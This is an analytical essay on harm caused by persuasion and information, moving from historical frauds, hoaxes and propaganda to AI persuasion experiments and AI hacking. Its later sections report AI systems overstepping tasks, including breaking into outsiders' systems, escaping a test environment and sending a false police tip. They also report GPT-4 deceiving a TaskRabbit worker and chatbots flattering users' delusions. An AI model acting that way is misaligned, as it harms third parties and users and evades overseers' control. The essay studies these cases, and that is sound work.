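| Rwandan hate radio, 1994 | Two transmitters, a staff, state help | Militias and civilians | 500,000 to a million deaths in the genocide | Perhaps a tenth of participation; disputed | The rebels' victory |
| NotPetya, 2017 | A state hacking unit and a leaked American tool | Software updates and infected computers | Several billion dollars, perhaps 10 | Nearly all | It had spread through most networks it could reach |
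| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | About a year of hacking; accomplices in Manila | The New York Fed, a Manila bank, casinos | $66 million lost, of $951 million ordered | Nearly all | A chance match with a sanctions list |
| Binance, 2026 | Almost five months of hacking under state protection | Employees' computers, money launderers | $6.3 billion | Nearly all | Binance revoked the thieves' permissions |
| AP hoax, 2013 | A stolen password and 71 characters | Traders and trading programs | A brief $136 billion fall in market value | Nearly all | A denial after five minutes |
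| Emulex hoax, 2000 | One email | A news distributor and traders | $110 million in investors' losses | Nearly all | A denial and a trading halt |
| London warehouse fire, 2024 | Messages and about €5,000 | One recruit and his contacts | £1.3 million | Nearly all | Firefighters, then arrests |
| Islamic State's remote plots in Europe, 2014–16 | Messages from abroad | Local sympathisers | At most 25 deaths | Unclear | Police work and air strikes on planners |
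| Arup, 2024 | A recorded deepfake meeting and messages | One employee, five bank accounts | $25.6 million | Nearly all | The employee checked with head office |
| Arson calls to Russians, 2022–24 | Up to hundreds of calls per victim | Deceived victims | 187 attacks, mostly minor; stolen savings | Nearly all | Police caught the victims, not the callers |

### Money and deaths

Even without any force, the financial damage could be far greater than the money spent to cause it. Reis cost the Bank of Portugal more than 700 times the price of his first printing order, and the London fire caused damage worth about 300 times what Earl's handlers paid him. These ratios are too high because they leave out the actors' time and failed attempts, but even a tenth of either would be large. Nobody outside Russia knows what NotPetya cost to make, but if it cost $50 million, $5 billion in damage would still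 be 100 times that.

State backing allowed hackers to do more, but Reis and Jakob didn't have it, and as far as anyone knows, neither did the hackers who attacked Jaguar Land Rover.

No one in these cases killed more than a thousand people with words alone. Three of the cases had death tolls that high, but other causes accounted for much of the harm in each. Rwanda had an army and militias that were already killing. In Albania, most of the dead were killed with guns that the state had left unguarded. The Xhosa case is harder to explain this way because no armed force made people obey, but the cattle epidemic and colonial rule both contributed. Heaven's Gate, which came closest to persuasion alone, ended in 39 deaths.

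Persuasion probably causes large financial losses more easily than mass death because a few people control a great deal of money, while nobody can kill thousands by processing an ordinary request. Access to two developers' machines was enough to reach $6.3 billion at Binance. Someone who wants to cause mass death has to persuade many people, and most people resist killing or dying far more than they resist paying an invoice. King Sarhili is the closest to an exception, since persuading him brought in much of a nation. Dangerous machinery could be another exception, though Ukraine's engineers reversed the 2015 blackout within hours.

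### Five possible conditions

Almost every actor used people or systems already in place. Waterlow had the plates for the banknotes, M.E.Doc already sent updates to most Ukrainian businesses, and Rwanda's militias had weapons. The leaders of the three sects had to gather and train their own followers, which took each of them about two decades. Albania's promoters also had to attract savers themselves, but with help from politicians and newspapers they did so in a few years. Existing people and systems seem to matter more for saving the actor time than for making the harm possible.

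Most actors also borrowed someone else's authority. Reis used the Bank of Portugal's authority, the callers in Russia used the security service's, and Nongqawuse had the ancestors' and the king's. Earl's handlers relied more on money, though the Wagner name may have helped. The Hammer Capital account, which posted about a tariff pause in 2025, started with almost no authority and gained it only when CNBC and Reuters repeated its claim.

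The third candidate is the lack of an independent way to check. It mattered most where someone impersonated a person or institution, as at Waterlow and Arup. Albania is the clearest exception. Many savers there heard official warnings but trusted their monthly interest more, and a second source protects people only if they trust it more than the person deceiving them. The Xhosa could also talk to sceptical neighbours.

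All three cases with more than a thousand deaths involved a crisis or a belief the actor could use. Silicon Valley Bank's real losses on its bonds also helped start the run on it. Thieves did not need an existing crisis or belief. Emulex, for example, was not in trouble when its shares lost more than half their value in 16 minutes.

Finally, the harm happened too fast to correct in only some of the cases. NotPetya infected Maersk's computers in seven minutes, but the Xhosa went on killing cattle for months after the first prophecy failed, and the governor of Albania's central bank warned the government throughout 1996. In the slow cases, the people who saw the danger could not or would not stop it. It is close to a truism that correction came too late in every case, since timely correction would have prevented the harm.

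None of the five conditions holds in every case. Because nearly all the evidence comes from attempts that worked, even a condition they all met might be just as common among failures. The Xhosa prophets before Nongqawuse are a rare comparison. They preached nearly the same message during the same crisis, but without the king's support. This suggests that royal support mattered more than the crisis, though one comparison can't prove it.

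### Campaigns that change few minds

Election campaigns are a good place to measure ordinary persuasion, because many people attempt it and researchers can randomly choose which voters a campaign contacts. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new studies of their own, in which canvassers talked to voters on their doorsteps. Contact in the last two months before a general election raised a candidate's support by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). Their best guess is that campaigns persuade about one in 800 of the voters they contact, and their most optimistic estimate is one in 175.

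Earlier contact seemed to work better when researchers measured its effect immediately, but the effect had disappeared when they measured again closer to the election. Kalla and Broockman argue that most voters rely on party labels and, by the last weeks, have also heard the arguments from both sides. Contact changed support by about 3 points in votes on ballot measures, which carry no party label. Kalla and Broockman also report an effect in primaries, although the confidence interval for the average effect there includes zero.

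An average effect near zero can include a large effect on a few people. Working America, which ran the canvassing, used early experiments to find out which voters it could persuade and then concentrated on them. In one state this won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition, according to a summary that Kalla and Broockman (2017) wrote for campaigners. This matters because fraudsters and recruiters also look for the few people who will say yes. But the method needed large experiments and worked only in some elections.

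Russia's fake American accounts in 2016 seem to have done no better than ordinary campaigns. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues compared survey answers from 1,496 American Twitter users with the posts in their feeds (*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, 2023). They found no meaningful link between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes or votes. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump, had about nine times as many exposures as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

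Its central estimate is that the posts reduced Trump's vote among these users by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78. If the top of that range is right and 0.78 per cent of users switched from Hillary Clinton to Trump, they would make up about 0.16 per cent of all voters, because only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter. The gap between the candidates would change by twice that, or about 0.3 points. Trump's margin was smaller than that in Michigan but larger in Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and Clinton needed all three to win.

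The study is observational, and it counts posts that appeared in a feed whether or not anyone read them. It also covers only Twitter. Columbia Journalism Review quotes the Esquire writer Jack Holmes, who compared this to "studying a minor stream to learn about the Mississippi River", because the Russian campaign had focused on Facebook.

The best argument that Russia did affect the election concerns stolen emails, and Jamieson (2019) makes it in *How Russian Hackers and Trolls Exploited U.S. Media in 2016*. At 3 pm on 7 October 2016, the American government blamed Russia for hacking. At about 4.05 the Washington Post published a recording of Trump boasting about grabbing women, and at 4.32 WikiLeaks began releasing emails that Russian military hackers had taken from Clinton's campaign chairman. The emails pushed the government's statement out of the news and gave reporters a story that hurt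 Clinton to run alongside the one that hurt Trump. Up to one voter in eight was still undecided as the election approached, and a shift of 78,000 votes in three states would have changed the result.

Jamieson shows how the leak could have changed votes, but not how many it changed. Her argument is compatible with the Twitter study, and *The Limited Room for Russian Troll Influence in 2016*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, treats the leaks and the fake accounts as separate questions. The fake accounts had to influence strangers who were already reading a great deal about politics, while the hackers had real documents that journalists passed on to large audiences. Eady and colleagues add that the fake accounts may have done the most harm by convincing Americans that the accounts had worked, thereby damaging trust in elections.

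### Why people are hard to fool, and when they are not

Religious recruiters do better than canvassers, but most people still turn them down. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed more than a thousand people who attended residential workshops of the Unification Church (the Moonies) around London in 1979. *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011) reports that 90 per cent did not join, and that most of those who did left within two years. So fewer than one guest in twenty stayed longer than two years. The rate among strangers in the street must have been much lower, since the guests had already agreed to attend. Many people thought Britain had tens of thousands of Moonies when it had fewer than 150.

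In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hugo Mercier attributes such failures to what he calls open vigilance. People compare a claim with what they already know and accept a surprising one only if they trust the source or hear a good argument. Advertisements and propaganda broadcasts usually offer neither, because audiences suspect the sender's motives and there is little time for argument. In experiments, people who guess the length of the Nile and then see someone else's guess move only about a third of the way towards it. Mercier thinks people reject true information more often than they accept false information.

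Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* agrees that people are not generally gullible but disputes that this makes deception rare. If people readily believe what fits their existing views, a deceiver can start from those views. Mercier himself once gave 20 euros to a stranger who claimed to be a doctor and to be without his wallet. He explains that he did so because it is awkward to call a respectable-looking man a fraud. The reviewer answers that every society has social conventions like this and people willing to exploit them.

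That reply fits the frauds well, especially the Russian arson calls, in which the callers relied on the victims' existing trust in the security service. Mercier's point about time also applies less to these frauds, because a caller who phones the same victim for days has plenty of time to argue. So would an AI that could hold thousands of conversations at once. His account is a good guide to propaganda aimed at millions of strangers, but less useful for understanding prolonged fraud against one person.

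### Why a low success rate may not protect anyone

Even one success in 800 would satisfy someone who could try often enough and needed to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *N* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

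If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent after 100 attempts, 63 per cent after 1,000 and above 99.99 per cent after 10,000. An attacker who makes 10,000 attempts can expect about ten successes.

Phishing, the use of deceptive emails to get people's passwords or access to their computers, shows the effect of repetition. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues report sending ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation. According to HR Dive, 10 per cent clicked on a link in the first month, and by the eighth month more than half had clicked on at least one. Repetition alone could explain this increase, which HR Dive takes to mean that employees became easier to fool. If a tenth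 of them clicked each month, independently of what they had done before, 57 per cent would have clicked at least once after eight months.

### Why real attempts are not independent

Targets often share the same strengths and weaknesses. Suppose a trick has a 90 per cent chance of working on nobody and a 10 per cent chance of working on one target in a hundred. The average success rate is again one in a thousand, but 10,000 attempts now produce at least one success only about 10 per cent of the time, and in those cases they produce about a hundred. Shared weaknesses can therefore make success rarer but much larger, as when NotPetya exploited the same flaws in one network after another.

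Failed attempts also warn other people. Let *q* be the chance that a failure exposes the trick, and suppose that nobody falls for it after that. However long the attacker keeps trying:

chance of ever succeeding = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and one failure in a hundred exposes the trick, the attacker has only a 9 per cent chance of ever succeeding. If only one failure in 10,000 exposes it, the chance is 91 per cent. The number of attempts matters less than whether each one is more likely to succeed or to expose the trick.

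Organisations can make such attempts more likely to be exposed. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months and gave them a button for reporting suspicious messages. The reports revealed new campaigns quickly, so a few wary employees could protect the rest. But training employees after they fell for a simulated email did not make them more resistant, and could even make them more susceptible. HR Dive reports that in the American trial, such training reduced the likelihood of clicking by only 2 per cent.

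But a warning only works if it reaches the next target, which is why the caller who posed as a policeman to American restaurants could use the same story for about a decade.

### When small successes add up

Ten successes in 10,000 attempts may have very little combined effect. Internet crime costs Americans billions of dollars a year, but the losses are spread across many separate victims and have not brought down the economy. Russia's recruits have set many fires in Europe without stopping aid to Ukraine.

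A larger plan usually needs several successes together, which increases the risk of exposure. Suppose it needs six accomplices and one person in ten agrees to help. The organiser must approach about 60 people, of whom 54 refuse. If each of those 54 independently has a 5 per cent chance of going to the police, the chance that none of them does is about 6 per cent. A plan that needs only one accomplice would involve about nine refusals and have a 63 per cent chance of staying secret. Islamic State's planners had a similar problem in Rochester, where every accomplice was working for the FBI.

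Small successes become much more dangerous when each one makes the next easier, as in a bank run, a Ponzi scheme that is still paying interest, or a network where each infected computer may hold passwords to other computers.

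## What AI systems have done by the same means

AI systems have talked people into giving money to charity, broken into company networks and sent the police a false tip that nobody had asked for. A person who picks a target and uses an AI to reach it is the information-only actor, with the AI as an intermediary, but an AI that does something its operator did not ask for comes closer to being the actor itself. Most of the striking results come from trials in which researchers paid people to listen, switched off safeguards or left out the defenders. The harm AI has added outside trials is harder to measure.

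### Persuasion in experiments

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of 19 language models, and then rated it again. The model argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. After conversations that lasted nine minutes on average, people were 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group. This figure measures how strongly people agreed, not how many changed sides, and is not directly comparable with the tiny effect that canvassers had on support for election candidates.

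Models persuaded best when they supplied a lot of information. Instructing them to focus on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than instructing them to tell stories or appeal to the listener's values did. Knowing about the listener added only about 0.4 points, though many people expect such knowledge to make AI especially manipulative. Conversation mattered more, as talking to GPT-4.5 moved people 52 per cent further than reading a 200-word message it had written.

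The researchers estimate that a model built with ten times more computing power would be only 1.6 points more persuasive, whereas two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. They also trained a second model to predict which replies would persuade, and used it to select a small open model's answers. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 to 9 points, at least as much as one version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download a small open model, so the rules that large AI companies set for their own products cannot fully control who has a persuasive AI.

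The models were less accurate when they were more persuasive. Of the 466,769 claims that the researchers could check, 81 per cent were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to concentrate on facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. By the researchers' estimate, the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people 15.9 points, and about 30 per cent of the claims they produced were inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model that the researchers told to make up information was no more persuasive than before. It is more likely that a model that states more facts also gets more of them wrong.

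Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then tested AI against unusually persuasive people. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues. The best performers could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
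|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In their coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Even so, no debater, canvasser or member of the public convincingly beat the AI's average. Among listeners who began by opposing a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

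The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Listeners were also poor at noticing errors, and inaccurate claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones.

### Lasting effects and behaviour

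A month after one of the 2025 experiments, people still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the original shift. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their listeners again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Nobody has yet tested whether regular conversations, rather than a single one, would sustain the effect.

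The AI also changed what people did. In one of the 2026 experiments, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by about 7 pence. Four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

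In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. Conversations with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but got signatures mostly from people who already had. Similarly, Straus found that RTLM in Rwanda seems to have mattered most to men who were already extreme.

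Signing a petition and giving away part of a £1 bonus are small sacrifices compared with what Albanian savers or the Xhosa gave up. The researchers also paid people to take part, and conversations with the debaters and canvassers typically lasted 14 minutes. Few people would let an unknown chatbot argue with them about politics for that long. The telephone fraudsters in Russia kept their victims on the line by frightening them about their savings, and no experiment can ethically test how well an AI would do that.

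### Chatbots and delusions

The longest conversations with AI take place outside laboratories. In 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, and came to believe that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. The New York Times analysed the whole conversation and found that he had asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether this was real, and that it had kept reassuring him. Unlike Sir William Waterlow, Brooks eventually checked elsewhere. He described the idea to a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false, and he stopped believing it.

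In August 2025 a man in Connecticut killed his mother and himself after months of conversations in which ChatGPT endorsed his paranoid suspicions, some of them about her. Her estate later sued OpenAI. The man already had serious mental health problems, so it is impossible to know whether he would have become violent without the chatbot.

That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. This figure does not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so a service with hundreds of millions of users would have many who showed such signs, whatever it told them. People who are becoming ill may also turn to a chatbot because they sleep badly and have stopped trusting their friends.

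A chatbot that agrees too readily could plausibly make a delusion worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too much. Chatbots have probably deepened some people's delusions, but nobody has a good estimate of how many. Unlike the leader of a sect, the chatbot had no apparent aim in these conversations, and OpenAI did not want this outcome.

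### Hackers with AI, and a test without them

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in only at a few important decisions. The hackers got into a few of the targets. They had told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences, so the AI was a deceived intermediary, much like the Russian pensioners who thought they were helping the security service. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic closed the hackers' accounts but published few technical details that outsiders could check.

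Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese hackers had used autonomous systems against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen is a defence contractor that sells cybersecurity services, so it has an interest in making the threat look serious. The security analyst Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, agrees that criminals use AI, for example to improve phishing messages and carry out parts of attacks, but he has seen little evidence that they often use it to find new flaws in software. They can still get in through years-old flaws, as NotPetya's makers did when they got into a server that nobody had updated.

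Tests give clearer evidence of what the newest models can do without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes a trial on a simulated company network that the institute built with strong security and no deliberate way in. The two OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April the institute had reported the first model to get through its small, weakly defended network.

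GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts to hack a network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, and the median cost was $168. The speed of progress surprised even the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reconsider their risk assessments, Zorz reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

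The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was watching the network and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. A defence team might have made a large difference. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that limit what the public can do with these models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every simulated network attack but in only 52 per cent of the tasks that tested evasion. It did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

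These results are still alarming, because many real companies have networks that are not fully hardened and that no one watches at night. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

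### Money and hired hands

Truth Terminal is the best-known case of an AI attracting money with words. Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, created the chatbot in 2024 and gave it an account on X, where it posted crude jokes and asked for money. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October an unknown person created a cryptocurrency token based on one of its jokes. The chatbot promoted the token, and within weeks its market value passed $1 billion.

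The token's market value was far larger than any sum that changed hands, as with the false report of an attack on the White House. The token later lost most of that value, so people who bought near the peak lost money to those who sold to them. The AI was also less independent than the story suggests, since Ayrey decided which of its posts to publish and looked after its wallet, and somebody else created the token. Many people bought it because an AI was promoting it, which would be much less novel a second time.

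AI systems have hired people too, though mostly for trivial jobs. In a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model persuaded a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out robots, claiming to be a person with poor eyesight. A researcher helped it use the website. In February 2026 a site called RentAHuman began to let AI agents hire people directly for physical tasks, and hundreds of thousands of people soon offered their services, by the site's own count.

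Much of the early work was publicity. One person was paid to hold up a sign saying that an AI had paid for it. A reporter for *Wired* who signed up that month earned nothing, and most of the offers he received were to promote AI companies. The people who had set up the agents wanted the publicity, so the AIs were not pursuing plans of their own. The site shows that an AI can find and pay a willing stranger for a small legal errand, as MIRI argued in response to Cegłowski's cat example. It provides no evidence that strangers would commit a crime for an AI or keep its secrets.

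Criminals have made more money by using AI in ordinary frauds, such as the one against Arup. The people who planned that fraud still had to arrange the bank accounts.

### Actions nobody asked for

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude went beyond its instructions on real websites. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, and got around restrictions to reach data that required payment or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the practical effects minimal.

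In one of these cases, which Fortune reported in October 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so apparently no detective pursued an innocent person because of it. But the police learned of it only after two months, a delay they called "unacceptable". Mark Jakob's false press release about Emulex was also a single message to an organisation that normally trusts what it receives, but it did far more damage because the distributor published it.

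Anthropic regards some earlier incidents as much more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four hacking tests in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to outsiders. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Claude could have mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise.

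That excuse is weaker for a test by the AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, its actions went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

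Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the company's own poor operational security and two faults in the models, which reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. None of this suggests a plan to gain power. But a model that breaks into a stranger's computer to finish an exercise can still do real damage, just as NotPetya damaged companies that may not have been its targets.

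These incidents seem to be rare, but they were hard to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests and found three break-ins. In August it found a fourth, from January 2026, that it had missed. A later search of 481 million records found no others as severe. But in the institute's test, about one run in five went wrong. How often a model misbehaves evidently depends heavily on its task and on whether it can reach the internet, so a low average across ordinary use is a poor guide to how often it will misbehave in hacking tests.

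The most complete attack that no one requested took place in July 2026. According to Booz Allen, an AI model found previously unknown flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into the working network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person had to choose the victim or direct the individual steps.

### Which limits AI weakens

AI helps such schemes most by removing the need for labour. The scam compounds in Southeast Asia and the callers who talked Russians into arson both needed many hours of conversation to win a victim's trust. A language model can hold thousands of conversations at once, in many languages, and keep each one going as long as needed. It would also probably have avoided the spelling mistake that lost the Bangladesh Bank thieves one of their payments.

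AI also reduces the time and money that skilled hacking takes. Hackers spent about a year working their way towards Bangladesh Bank's payment computers, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra needed a few hours and less than $200 for a typical run against a simulated company. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because the simulated network had no staff who might notice an intruder and the price excludes the enormous cost of building the model. But an attacker who rents or downloads a model doesn't pay that cost, just as the makers of NotPetya didn't pay to develop EternalBlue.

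AI improves an attacker's odds only if it makes each attempt more convincing or harder to recognise. It can probably do both, since it argues well and can word every message differently. Making more attempts in less time does not improve the odds by itself, because any failure can still expose the trick. Thousands of attempts through one company's model also leave records in one place, and Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign by monitoring its own service.

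A prison sentence like Jakob's presumably deters other students. It cannot deter an AI program in the same way, although it can still deter the person who runs one. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a defender who learns how to fool one copy may be able to fool them all.

Other limits have hardly changed. Thieves must still find someone to exchange stolen cryptocurrency for usable money, and people hired online are no more reliable when an AI hires them. A telephone call to head office would still expose a fake meeting like the one at Arup. Victims can also recover by disconnecting machines and restoring backups. The trial on the simulated network ended once the models had compromised it, so it did not measure how long they could have kept control against such efforts.

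An AI also needs computers, which usually belong to someone else. Anthropic could cut off the hackers by closing their accounts, but no company has that control over a North Korean intelligence officer. This protection disappears when attackers run an open model on their own machines, so the small model that learned to match GPT-4o at persuasion matters more than one would expect from its modest score.

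### Extinction and superhuman persuasion

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the study behind Michael Vermeer's article in Scientific American, starts with human extinction and works backwards to what an AI would need to cause it. Vermeer and his colleagues considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate global warming with powerful greenhouse gases. They thought a nuclear war was very unlikely to kill everyone, even if an AI could start one. They could not rule out extinction by the other two, but found that either would be extremely difficult to bring about. Someone or something would have to make and spread the germs or gases on a vast scale, and people would probably have time to notice and respond. An AI without a body would need a lot of help or control of many machines.

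Arguments about superhuman persuasion consider a single conversation and ask how much help an AI could get from the listener through words alone. An AI might be as persuasive as a good salesman, or as the most charismatic leaders in history, or it might even be able to make almost anyone do almost anything. In experiments, current models changed people's opinions in short written conversations more effectively than expert humans did. This is a real advance, but getting a listener to risk prison would take far greater persuasive ability, and controlling what any listener does would take more still.

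The argument for expecting AI to become more persuasive is that human leaders have sometimes induced people to give up everything they had, and an AI could speak to millions of people separately. It could also become an adviser they consulted every day and had good reason to trust. Fifteen-minute experiments between strangers may badly underestimate how persuasive such an adviser could be, as Allan Brooks's 300 hours with ChatGPT suggest.

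The opposing argument is that great intelligence does not remove the limits of a conversation. The listener can leave, ask someone else or refuse, and many persuasive prisoners talk to their guards every day but stay locked up. Famous leaders also owed much to their circumstances, as Nongqawuse did. Tailoring arguments to individuals added less than half a point in the 2025 study, which is some evidence that an AI could not find the right words for each person. Far fewer of Milgram's volunteers obeyed when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone.

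Neither approach provides much information about harm worse than a large fraud but short of extinction. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) suggests one way such harm could arise: cyberattacks, disinformation and other harms from AI might each be survivable alone but make one another worse until together they caused a catastrophe. He argues only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and he deliberately leaves out how AI might strengthen defences.

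The historical cases support the part of his argument about harms making one another worse. Albania's pyramid schemes, for example, would probably have led to far fewer deaths without the unguarded armouries. There is much less such evidence from AI, since the incidents of 2025 and 2026 were mostly separate and people contained them one at a time.
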